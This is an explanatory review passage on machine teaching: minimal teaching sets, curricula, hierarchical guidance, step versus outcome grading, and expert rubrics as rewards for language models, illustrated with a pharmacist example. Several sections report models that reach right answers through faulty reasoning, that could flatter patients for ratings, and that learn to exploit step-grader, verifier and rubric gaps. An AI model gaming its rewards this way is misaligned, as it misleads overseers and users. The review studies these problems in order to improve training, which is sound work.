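Machine teaching has a second meaning in computer science, where it refers to finding the smallest set of examples that will teach a learner something the teacher already knows. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, illustrate this with a threshold on a line from 0 to 1. Points at or above the threshold are positive, and points below it are negative. Suppose the learner has to locate the threshold to within 0.01:

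- With random labeled points, the learner knows only that the threshold lies between the highest negative point and the lowest positive one. The average gap between n random points is about 1/n, so it needs roughly 100 labels.
- If the learner can choose its questions, it can ask about the middle of the remaining interval each time and halve it. Seven questions shrink the interval to 1/2⁷, or about 0.008.
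- A teacher who knows the threshold can give one negative example just below it and one positive example just above it. Two examples are enough for any level of precision.

Each label still carries at most 1 bit. The additional information comes from where the teacher placed the points. To teach a limit on paracetamol, the pharmacist could say that four tablets a day is acceptable and five is not. An expert could do something similar with a pairwise preference by writing two answers that differ only in the drug they recommend, paracetamol or naproxen.

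However, the teacher needs to know how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a learner that fits a line y = θx. If it uses ordinary least squares, a single point on the line teaches it the slope θ. But some learners also penalize large slopes, by minimizing (θx − y)² + λθ². If the true slope is 2 and λ is 0.5, the correct example (1, 2) produces a slope of only 1.33. To teach a slope of 2, the teacher would have to give the false example (1, 3). If the teacher doesn't know λ, no finite set of examples is guaranteed to teach the slope exactly. Nobody can predict how a large neural network will generalize this precisely, so the two-example result is a best case.

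People also fall short of the ideal teacher, even when teaching a simple threshold. In *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016) asked online workers to teach an imaginary robot that they would pay at most $19,000 for a car, using as few examples as possible. The ideal teacher would say that $19,000 is acceptable and $19,001 is not. Of the 38 people who chose their own examples, 12 gave just those two, while 15 stopped before they had given the robot enough information. When the computer chose the questions instead, everyone needed 14 answers. In a third version, people could offer up to two examples before the computer asked about anything still unresolved. Every participant in this version succeeded, using 6.6 examples on average.

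Using fewer examples didn't save much time. In a harder task, with both a lower and an upper price limit, people labeled 17.3 prices per minute when the computer chose them, but only 2.8 when they had to think of their own. Both groups took about a minute, and 22 of the 37 people who chose their own examples stopped too early. People had an advantage in finding rare cases, though. The computer needed 14 answers to find its first acceptable price, whereas a person could have named one immediately. An expert who knows that thrush gel affects warfarin can likewise supply that example without waiting for it to come up.

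### Whether the order of lessons matters

The ideal teacher of a threshold uses the hardest cases, which lie right next to the boundary. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Machine Teaching* page, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu found in 2011 that people instead start with the clearest cases. Starting with easy cases can make sense for a learner that changes a little after every example. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) simulated a teacher that picks the best examples for such a learner, and the teacher tended to pick easy examples first and harder ones later. Researchers call training in this order curriculum learning.

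A series of lessons determines which situations the learner meets and when. For language models that already have some ability, order alone seems to matter little. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic problems and logic puzzles. They compared random order with several schedules, including easy to hard and hard to easy, using the same number of training updates for each. They tested the models on problems harder than any in training.

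No schedule had a consistent advantage. On the longest arithmetic problems, with at least 11 reasoning steps, a small Llama model improved from 3% correct to 27% when trained in random order and 28% when trained in easy-to-hard order. Mordig and colleagues caution that they used synthetic problems and medium-sized models, and that order might affect how quickly a model learns even if it doesn't affect the final result.

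Order did affect speed in a study of pretraining, the stage when a language model first learns from large amounts of general text. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 models, ordering the text by automatic measures such as readability and variety of vocabulary. The better curricula reached the accuracy of random-order training in 18 to 45% fewer steps. When the researchers sorted a fixed set of text strictly from easy to hard, most of the advantage had disappeared by the end of training. Using a curriculum only as a warm-up before random-order training gave lasting improvements of up to 3.5%.

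Other studies suggest that a curriculum can make training more stable. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), language models learned to design neural networks. Training on the same examples in random order matched the curriculum's best results at most stages, but performance varied more, and at one point none of 15 generated designs worked. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) also found signs of this effect, mainly in smaller models. However, sorting by difficulty also changed when the models saw text from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the greater stability.

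*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports more positive results. Its easy-to-hard schedules improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model, especially on hard and out-of-distribution problems. But one schedule quickly reduces the share of easy problems, so the model may also have practiced more on hard ones than it would have with balanced sampling.

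Lessons can make a much larger difference to agents that learn by trial and error. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), agents trained with a structured curriculum succeeded 100% of the time. With a short training budget, agents trained on random sequences of environments succeeded 10% of the time, and sorting those sequences by complexity raised this to 13%. With a longer budget, agents trained on random sequences succeeded 63% of the time. The choice of environments mattered far more than sorting them. One likely reason lessons make a larger difference to these agents is that an agent that never reaches its goal has no reward to learn from, whereas most of Mordig and colleagues' language models could solve some of the problems before training.

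Choosing good lessons doesn't necessarily take an expert. *Autonomous Curriculum Design via Relative Entropy Based Task Modifications* (Satici, Wang and Roberts, 2025) describes a program that directs an agent's practice toward situations where its policy is most uncertain. This worked better than a random curriculum or training directly on the final task. But a program can only choose from situations that its simulator or dataset can produce. If the pharmacist writes a lesson about patients who say "my heart pills", the main benefit may be adding such patients to the training data.

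### How well people take their own knowledge apart

To teach by concepts, experts must be able to name the parts of what they know, which Simard and colleagues regarded as a skill that takes practice. They pointed out that a student might learn all the features of a programming language in two weeks and still not know how to start writing Tetris, while most programmers can write the game after 6 to 12 months.

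Ng, Suh and Ramos, in *Understanding and Supporting Knowledge Decomposition for Machine Teaching*, noted that researchers knew little about how people break down their knowledge to teach a machine. They studied what kinds of knowledge people offer and what they find difficult when teaching a learner to classify text, then proposed tools that might help.

Ramos, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?*, asked 20 people to teach an imaginary system to label documents as being about business, food or both. Researchers played the system and said what it did and didn't understand. Participants often gave rules, such as labeling a document "food" if it contained more than five food words. They also wanted to mark some evidence as stronger than other evidence. Although they knew a document could have both labels, many looked for features that belonged to only one,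 and some dismissed "money" as too general. Dismissing such features could waste useful knowledge, since a learning algorithm can combine many clues that would be unreliable on their own.

People also tend to leave out exceptions until they see one. Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues (2020), in *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models*, asked 12 people at a large technology company to explain a visual concept to an imaginary learner called Pixie. The concepts were a person playing tennis, a person riding a bicycle, and a bird's nest in use. Participants first described the usual case, then revised their explanations when they saw pictures that didn't fit, as one participant did after seeing a very unusual nest. Eight of the 12 said they tried to adapt to what they thought Pixie knew, and several wanted to know more about what it could see or understand.

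These were everyday concepts, and an experienced pharmacist may remember more exceptions without help. Still, one who starts with the usual case might write careful rules about ibuprofen tablets and think of thrush gel only after seeing a question about it. Showing the pharmacist varied real questions before the rules are final could bring out some of these exceptions, as the pictures did for Sultanum and colleagues' participants.

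## Subgoals and step-by-step grading

An expert who has divided a task into subgoals can give feedback on one part at a time. Suppose the pharmacist's model asks which medicines a patient takes and correctly checks each pair for interactions, but misjudges how serious one interaction is. The pharmacist only has to correct that misjudgment. A pairwise preference between whole conversations wouldn't show which step was wrong.

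### Correcting only the part that failed

Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, built a training procedure on this idea and called it hierarchical guidance. The learner has a top-level policy that chooses the next subgoal, and a separate policy for each subgoal that chooses individual actions. Training starts with a few demonstrations that show both. The learner then practices, and the expert responds to each attempt in four steps:

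1. Check whether the attempt achieved the overall goal. If it did, give no more feedback.
2. If it failed, name the right subgoal at each point where the learner chose one.
3. Go through the learner's choices in order for as long as they were right, checking whether the learner reached each subgoal.
4. At the first correct subgoal that the learner failed to reach, label the right action at every step of that part, then stop.

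The expert therefore never labels actions for a skill the learner has already mastered, or in situations the learner reached only by making an earlier mistake.

Le and colleagues compared this with flat imitation, which ignores subgoals. They used DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the right action at every step of the learner's own failed attempts. Copying demonstrations alone is less reliable, because one small mistake can put the learner in a situation that no demonstration covered.

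### How much effort this saves

Le and colleagues proved an upper limit on the expert's effort under each method. They assumed that the learner starts with a finite list of candidate policies that includes the expert's, and that it always does what most of the remaining candidates would do. Each correction then eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. If the list starts with about a million candidates (20 bits), the learner can make at most 20 mistakes.

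Let m be the number of bits needed to identify the top-level plan, s the number needed for each skill, k the number of skills, and H the number of subgoals in an attempt. Leaving out the cost of checking the final result of every attempt, which is the same for both methods, the limits are

Hierarchical guidance: (m + ks)(C_subgoals + H·C_check) + ks·C_actions

Flat imitation: (m + ks)·C_all

C_subgoals is the cost of labeling every subgoal in an attempt, C_check is the cost of checking whether the learner reached one subgoal, C_actions is the cost of labeling every action toward one subgoal, and C_all is the cost of labeling every action in the attempt. Each failed attempt contains at least one mistake, so there can be at most m + ks failed attempts. Under hierarchical guidance, at most ks of these attempts require action labels.

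Suppose a task has 10 subgoals of 100 steps each and uses 5 distinct skills. Identifying each skill takes 20 bits, and identifying the top-level plan takes another 20. Le and colleagues considered it reasonable to count each label and each check as one unit of effort, since a check only requires looking at the final state.

| | Hierarchical guidance | Flat imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts, at most | 20 + 5 × 20 = 120 | 120 |
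| Labeling subgoals | 120 × 10 = 1,200 | None |
| Checking subgoals | 120 × 10 = 1,200 | None |
| Labeling actions | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 120 × 1,000 = 120,000 |
| Total | 12,400 | 120,000 |

The reduction is nearly tenfold, but it depends on the size of the subgoals. With the same number of bits, dividing the 1,000 steps into 2 subgoals of 500 would require up to 50,480 units, and dividing them into 100 subgoals of 10 would require up to 25,000.

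It also depends on checks taking little effort. An expert can see at a glance whether a robot has reached an elevator, but the pharmacist may have to read a whole exchange to decide whether the model judged an interaction correctly. If each check took as much effort as labeling 100 actions, the limit for hierarchical guidance would rise to 131,200, more than for flat imitation.

Both totals are worst cases, so flat imitation might not take ten times as much work in practice. They also leave out the work of devising the subgoals. Le and colleagues assumed that a learner that reaches the right subgoals in the right order always completes the task, but a pharmacist who forgot a subgoal could approve every part of a conversation that still ended in bad advice.

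### Mazes and Montezuma's Revenge

Le and colleagues tested the method on mazes of 16 rooms with randomly placed doors and lava to avoid. Each subgoal was to enter the room to the north, south, east or west, or to go to the target if it was in the same room. A program that calculated the best route served as the expert. With hierarchical guidance, the success rate on new mazes approached 100% in fewer than 1,000 episodes. Flat imitation succeeded less often and required more expert effort. The mazes had about 11 subgoals of 5 steps each, and for tasks of that size the limits guarantee only about a twofold reduction in expert effort.

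In another version, the expert only chose subgoals, and the learner worked out the actions by trial and error. Hierarchical reinforcement learning, which had the same subgoals but no expert to choose among them, earned no reward in the full mazes. Even when it started halfway along the best route, its success rate leveled off at 30%.

They repeated the comparison on the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to fetch a key and open a door. This takes over 200 actions, and reinforcement learning without subgoals often scored zero. The four subgoals were to reach the bottom of the stairs on the right, get the key, return to the stairs, and open the door. Of 100 runs with expert guidance, each limited to 4 million frames, 89 learned to reach the first two subgoals, 81 the first three, and just over half all four. Without the expert's choices, no run learned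 to get the key, even though the researchers had reduced the task to the first two subgoals.

Both methods used the same automatic detectors to tell when the agent had reached a subgoal, so the difference came from the expert's choice of what to do next. Without that guidance, the agent practiced its skills in unhelpful situations and trained on the resulting failures.

A person would need to order the four subgoals only once and wouldn't need to be able to play the game. Choosing one of the 24 possible orders conveys less than 5 bits of information, although the designers also had to define the subgoals and write the detectors. A program then supplied the labels during training, over 20,000 of them in six of the runs. Neither experiment used a human expert's feedback or compared subgoals with pairwise preferences.

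### Subgoals from ordinary people

Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, collected subgoals from people with no special expertise. Ten people each marked two subgoals in a maze of four rooms and two more in a game about steering a ball around obstacles. Five people described in writing how a robot arm should pick up a box and move it, as if teaching their child. All five gave the same two subgoals, first moving to where the arm could grasp the box and then grasping it.

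The researchers defined a potential Φ equal to a constant times the number of subgoals reached so far, and added γΦ(new) − Φ(old) to the reward at each step. This is the potential shaping described earlier, so it can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. They compared this method with randomly placed subgoals and with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Average training needed | Human subgoals | Random subgoals | No subgoals |
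|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms: episodes to get the route down to 50 steps | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 |
| Ball game: episodes to get the route down to 1,000 steps | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 |
| Robot arm: epochs to reach 60% success | 75.1 | 175 | 110 |

Human subgoals gave the fastest learning in each row, but not all of the differences were statistically significant. In the four rooms, none were. In the ball game, human and random subgoals were both significantly better than none, but did not differ significantly from each other. With the robot arm, human subgoals were significantly better than random ones, but not significantly better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

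Random subgoals probably did well in the four rooms because about 65% of them happened to lie on an optimal route. About 20% did in the ball game, and none did with the robot arm. This suggests that human knowledge matters most when useful subgoals are hard to find by chance.

The results also depend on how the algorithm uses the subgoals. When the researchers raised the potential only while the agent was at a subgoal, the agent lost the bonus as soon as it moved on. With the same human subgoals, it then needed 376 episodes in the four rooms instead of 36. In a companion paper, *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021), apparently based on the same participants, the agent learned how much each stage was worth. It then needed significantly fewer episodes in the ball game with human subgoals (57) than with random ones (89).

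Okudo and Yamada assumed that people find it easier to name subgoals than to demonstrate a whole task, but they didn't test this. They suspected it depends on the task having a visible structure. Half of the participants put a subgoal in a hallway between the four rooms, but in a single open room they might not have known where to put one.

### Grading steps instead of answers

Language models often solve problems in written steps, and an expert can check each step separately. Process supervision grades every step, while outcome supervision grades only the final result. In mathematics, the outcome reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The process reward is the sum Σ rₜ, where rₜ is the grade for step t.

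Under outcome supervision, the learner can still see all the steps, but it has no labels showing which were right. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) also defines an intermediate form, in which the learner receives a label every k steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the main tradeoff. Outcome rewards are easy to collect if a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step caused a failure. Process rewards give more detail, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified.

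Outcome grades and pairwise preferences both judge whole outputs, though a grade scores one output and a preference compares two. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) treats preferences between complete outputs as an extension of outcome supervision. Comparing process and outcome supervision therefore tests one difference between task decomposition and ordinary preferences, which is whether the feedback applies to parts or to the whole.

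### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback for language models. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. One version learned from solutions written by people. Another started from five worked examples, generated its own solutions, and learned from those that ended in the right answer. The researchers then hired people to look for mistakes in the reasoning behind correct answers.

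They also trained reward models to pick the best of 96 solutions. For the step grader, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels. They trained the outcome grader only on whether the final answer was right.

| Training and selection | Wrong answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
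| Human-written solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions, outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions, step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions plus reinforcement learning, outcome grader used for both training and selection | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions plus reinforcement learning, step grader used for both training and selection | 12.9% | 3.8% |

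Models trained on final answers produced almost as many correct answers as models trained on full solutions, with 1 to 4 tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds. But 19.8% of their correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. One solution included the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the right number. The rates are uncertain because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

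The first two rows differ in more than the level of detail, since the human-written solutions were also demonstrations. The graders are more directly comparable, and the type of label made little difference to them. The outcome grader's predictions matched 85% of the human step labels but only 77% of the outcome labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

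They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics. Bad steps seldom lead to right answers in mathematics, but a model that answers patients could get high ratings by flattering them. Grading each action separately removes part of that incentive, because the model gains nothing from an action that only improves its later ratings.

Faulty reasoning matters to the pharmacist even when the advice is right. A model might advise against ibuprofen because "it's a tablet, and tablets interact with warfarin". Grading only the advice would reward this answer, while grading the reasoning could expose the bad rule before a patient asked about thrush gel. This only works if the model writes down the rule it actually uses, a condition discussed in a later section.

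In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) moved to the harder problems in the MATH dataset and collected 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps. When used to choose among many solutions from a language model, the step grader selected a correct one for 78% of a representative set of test problems, compared with 72% for an outcome grader. The two graders were trained on different solutions, but step labels also did better in smaller experiments that used the same solutions for both. Step labels helped more when the researchers concentrated on labeling wrong solutions that looked convincing.

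Later models still reach right answers through wrong reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution in which the model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and gave the correct answer, x = 73, in the next line. In the olympiad solutions that people annotated for *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), logical fallacies and guessing accounted for most of the flawed reasoning.

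*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. That is similar to the rates from 2022, but these questions were far harder and the researchers counted any false statement as an error.

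Step labels are also harder to agree on. In a pilot for the same study, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% on exactly where the first error was.

### Whether step grading still helps

Step grading can still help a small model a lot. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. The process reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. The model answered 63.7% of problems correctly when trained on this reward alone, compared with 53.8% when trained on final answers. A small model rarely gets the whole problem right at first, so partial credit gives it more to learn from.

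However, the reasoning didn't improve along with the answers. On 45 questions the researchers examined more closely, 22% of the step-graded model's solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% of the outcome-graded model's. The step-graded solutions were also longer and contradicted themselves more often, so a model can evidently match the reference's calculations without following its argument. Grading that put 90% of the weight on steps and 10% on the final answer did better, with 61.1% correct answers and 60% sound solutions.

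Jia and colleagues questioned whether step labels are necessary in principle. If the total reward is the sum of rewards for each step, a learner with enough varied examples can estimate the step rewards from the totals, much as someone could work out the price of each item from a pile of receipts that show only totals. They proved that the error in judging a policy this way is at most proportional to

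H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of examples, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the examples cover the situations and actions that the policy produces, with larger values for worse coverage. They concluded that outcome supervision is no harder statistically, apart from factors that grow as a power of H.

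Those factors can be large. For a fixed error, the bound requires n to grow with H³, so a task with 10 times as many steps might need 1,000 times as many examples. The result also concerns how much reward a policy earns, and a policy can earn full reward with faulty reasoning if the reward depends only on the final answer.

Experiments suggest that outcome labels can teach a model to grade steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model graded each step of a solution and then predicted whether the final answer was right. Its reward depended only on that prediction, but checking the steps helped it predict correctly. After training on 3,200 solutions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning. It beat every trained step grader in the comparison, including those trained on step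 labels. The method should work less well where the quality of the steps has little to do with the outcome.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy rewarded by a step grader can learn to exploit the grader's errors instead of reasoning better, and advises against relying on such a grader as the main reward. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final answer reliably, but the pharmacist would need people or a learned model to grade outcomes as well as steps.

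### Step grading on unfamiliar problems

The evidence on generalization is mixed. Uesato and colleagues tested their GSM8K models on pre-algebra problems from MATH. All the models got 60 to 70% of the answers wrong, with no noticeable pattern by type of supervision. Lightman and colleagues tested their graders on 224 questions from recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics. The step grader picked a correct solution for 73% of the questions, compared with 64% for the outcome grader.

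Later work found that step graders often do poorly on problems unlike those they were trained on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues (2024) that existing step graders typically failed to generalize to mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models simply prompted to criticize each step. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also reports that step graders can be inaccurate on complex and out-of-distribution tasks, and can systematically score steps too high. Neither finding shows that outcome graders would do better on the same problems.

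Finer grading may not be enough, partly because step labels don't remove the need for coverage in Jia and colleagues' bound. If a policy reaches a situation that never appeared in the examples, C becomes infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

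## Expert rubrics as rewards for language models

A rubric divides an answer into criteria, whereas step grading divides up the work that leads to the answer. An expert can therefore write a rubric even for a task with no fixed sequence of steps, such as advising patients. Developers had mostly used rubrics to test language models, but in 2025 several groups began using rubric scores as training rewards.

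### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own list of weighted criteria. During training, the policy writes several answers to the prompt. A verifier, which is another language model, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. The reward for answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ(x, y) is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

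Suppose the pharmacist writes this rubric for the question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin:

- states the bleeding risk (+5)
- says to ask the prescriber (+3)
- names a usual alternative, such as paracetamol (+2)
- calls the combination safe (−5)

Gunjal and colleagues phrase criteria about errors as things to avoid, so the last criterion becomes "doesn't call the combination safe" and is worth 5 points. The weights then add up to 15. An answer that states the risk, says to ask the prescriber and doesn't call the combination safe scores (5 + 3 + 5)/15, or 13/15. If it also names paracetamol, it scores 15/15. It would still score 15/15 if it falsely added that vitamin K makes warfarin stronger, because no criterion mentions vitamin K. A later section covers how models learn to exploit such gaps.

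Gunjal and colleagues then trained the policy on these rewards using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of answers to the same prompt. To calculate each answer's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training should make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

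*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes another way to score the same rubric, which is to subtract points for errors and divide by the sum of the positive weights only. The table shows both scores for a group of four answers.

| Answer | Avoiding the error earns 5 | The error costs 5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the risk and says to ask the prescriber | 13/15 | 8/10 | +1.21 |
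| Only states the risk | 10/15 | 5/10 | +0.61 |
| Declines to answer | 5/15 | 0/10 | −0.40 |
| Only says the combination is safe | 0/15 | −5/10 | −1.41 |

The advantages are the same under both conventions, because one score is a shifted and rescaled version of the other. But Rao and Callison-Burch's software also raises negative scores to 0. A response that declines to answer would then earn the same reward as one that calls the combination safe, although only the second could lead a patient to take the drugs together.

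A weighted sum also lets good points make up for a dangerous error. An answer could state the risk, mention the prescriber and paracetamol, and still conclude that a few ibuprofen tablets are safe. It would score 10/15, the same as an answer that only states the risk. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, prevent this by setting the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. They used the rule for questions about images, but the pharmacist could use it too.

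Like partial credit for steps, a rubric can provide a training signal even when every answer is poor. Under a yes-or-no reward, a model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails, because every answer gets the same reward. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that this happens to 43% of groups of eight when each answer has a 10% chance of success. When they trained a model to rewrite search queries, rewards varied within 44% of groups if they combined a rubric with automatic measures of search quality, compared with 6.5% under a yes-or-no reward.

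### Why criterion labels contain more than a preference

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that you can turn labels on each criterion into a pairwise preference by comparing the two answers' totals, but you can't tell from a preference which criteria either answer met.

Suppose answers A and B both state the risk and neither calls the combination safe, but A says to ask the prescriber while B names paracetamol. A scores 13 and B scores 12. The labels are enough to work out that A wins, but someone who knows only that A won can't tell that A left out paracetamol or that B left out the prescriber. Four yes-or-no labels on each of two answers can combine in 256 ways, and A wins in 112 of them. Even with the criteria and their weights, a learner could only narrow the labels to those 112 combinations, and a reward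 model trained on preferences starts without either.

The labels contain more information than the preference derived from the rubric, but the pharmacist's own preference can reflect tacit knowledge that the rubric leaves out.

GRPO also discards much of the detail, because the policy trains on each answer's total score rather than the label for each criterion. The total still shows how much better one answer is than another, which a pairwise preference doesn't. Developers can also use the labels to see which criteria the policy keeps failing.

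One experiment gives some idea of what is lost by reducing rubric scores to pairs. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to use software tools safely. They trained one version on rubric scores with GRPO. For another, they sampled 12 answers to each prompt, used the same scoring method to pick the best and worst, and trained on these pairs with DPO. Across four safety tests, the average failure rate fell from 52.7% to 15.9% with rubric rewards and to 37.6% with pairs. The rubric version also kept more of its general ability to use tools. However, the rubric version trained on its own new outputs throughout, while the DPO version trained on a fixed set, so the pairs may not be the main reason the DPO version did worse. A language model wrote the rubrics, so the experiment didn't compare two kinds of human input.

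### Whether the verifier agrees with the expert

The pharmacist writes the criteria once, and the verifier labels every answer the policy produces. This saves a great deal of expert time, but only if the verifier applies the criteria as the pharmacist would.

The most widely used evidence comes from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 is used to grade answers against these criteria. Physicians also graded answers on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, so their judgments can be compared with GPT-4.1's.

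*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 on macro-F1 against the physicians' labels. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing met and unmet criteria, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that physicians scored only 0.672 against one another, and that Gemma-4-31B, a model with downloadable weights, scored 0.698. Models therefore match individual physicians about as well as physicians match each other on these criteria. These scores don't show how well models judge the far more numerous criteria that were each written for a single conversation, such as whether an answer gives the right dose.

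Specialist material seems harder to judge. In Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues' *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), every verifier agreed less with human labels on expert science questions than on general ones. On university chemistry exams, Rao and Callison-Burch's verifier matched the human graders on 78% of criteria, and on 81% when given five graded examples.

Yu and colleagues point out that a verifier's errors matter more in training than in testing because the policy can learn to exploit them, just as it can learn to exploit a step grader's errors.

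### Rubrics compared with a single rating

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the simplest baseline, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without seeing a rubric. Models trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher than this baseline on HealthBench, in relative terms. A similar experiment with science prompts produced a gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions.

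GPT-4o-mini, the judge used to train both models, also graded the HealthBench answers. But only one model had been trained to meet lists of criteria, which HealthBench also uses to award points. GPQA avoids this problem because its questions have fixed answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

The best results came from having the judge read the whole rubric and give the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This did better than the formula above, which adds up the weights of the criteria met, so the rubric seems to have helped mainly by showing the judge what to look for. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did poorly, which suggests that the criteria need to fit the prompt.

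A second experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. It included rubrics written by physicians and rubrics written by a model, with and without a reference answer to work from.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
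| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, almost as much as giving it a rubric written without the reference answer. Turning the reference answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. Part of the benefit attributed to rubrics can therefore come from giving the judge more information about the right answer, whether or not that information is in a rubric.

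Imitation may have done worst because the experts' answers didn't meet the experts' own criteria. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubricon* that the human-written answers in HealthBench don't score highly on the physicians' rubrics. People can apparently list more requirements than they satisfy in their own answers.

None of the baselines in *Rubrics as Rewards* was a reward model trained on preferences, so the gains reveal little about how rubrics compare with pairwise preferences. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, compared the two more directly, but for judging answers rather than training models. They used RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs of answers with human preferences and human-written rubrics. Guessing would pick the preferred answer 50% of the time. A model given the human rubrics picked it 83.1% of the time, and Skywork, a reward model trained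 on preferences, picked it 61.0% of the time.

RubricBench contains pairs chosen because their surface features mislead judges, which puts a reward model like Skywork at a disadvantage. The model using the rubrics was also larger, with 120 billion parameters to Skywork's 8 billion. But size can't explain the whole difference, because the larger model was right only 55.2% of the time without a rubric.

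In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closer to a training comparison. Their rubric-based reward model beat others of similar size by 8.4% on tests of judging, and the advantage carried over to policies trained with it. They used existing preference data to check their rubrics. A later section discusses this combination.

### What the expert adds

Language models can write rubrics in seconds, so it makes sense for experts to write them only if theirs are better. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell expert-written data to AI developers, including Scale AI (Gunjal's and Rezaei's teams) and Handshake AI (Tkachenko's team). These companies benefit when expert rubrics look valuable, although some of their results suggest the opposite.

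In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer. Rubrics the model wrote without the reference answer did 2.8 points worse than the physicians'. The pharmacist might therefore get much the same benefit by writing one good answer and letting a model extract the criteria from it.

Rezaei and colleagues found a larger role for people. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts and, separately, on expert-written science and mathematics problems. They kept the prompts the same and varied the reward. The table shows some of their results.

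| Test | Single rating | Model-written rubrics | Human-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New general prompts, rubric score | 58.8 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| New expert problems, rubric score | 36.7 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
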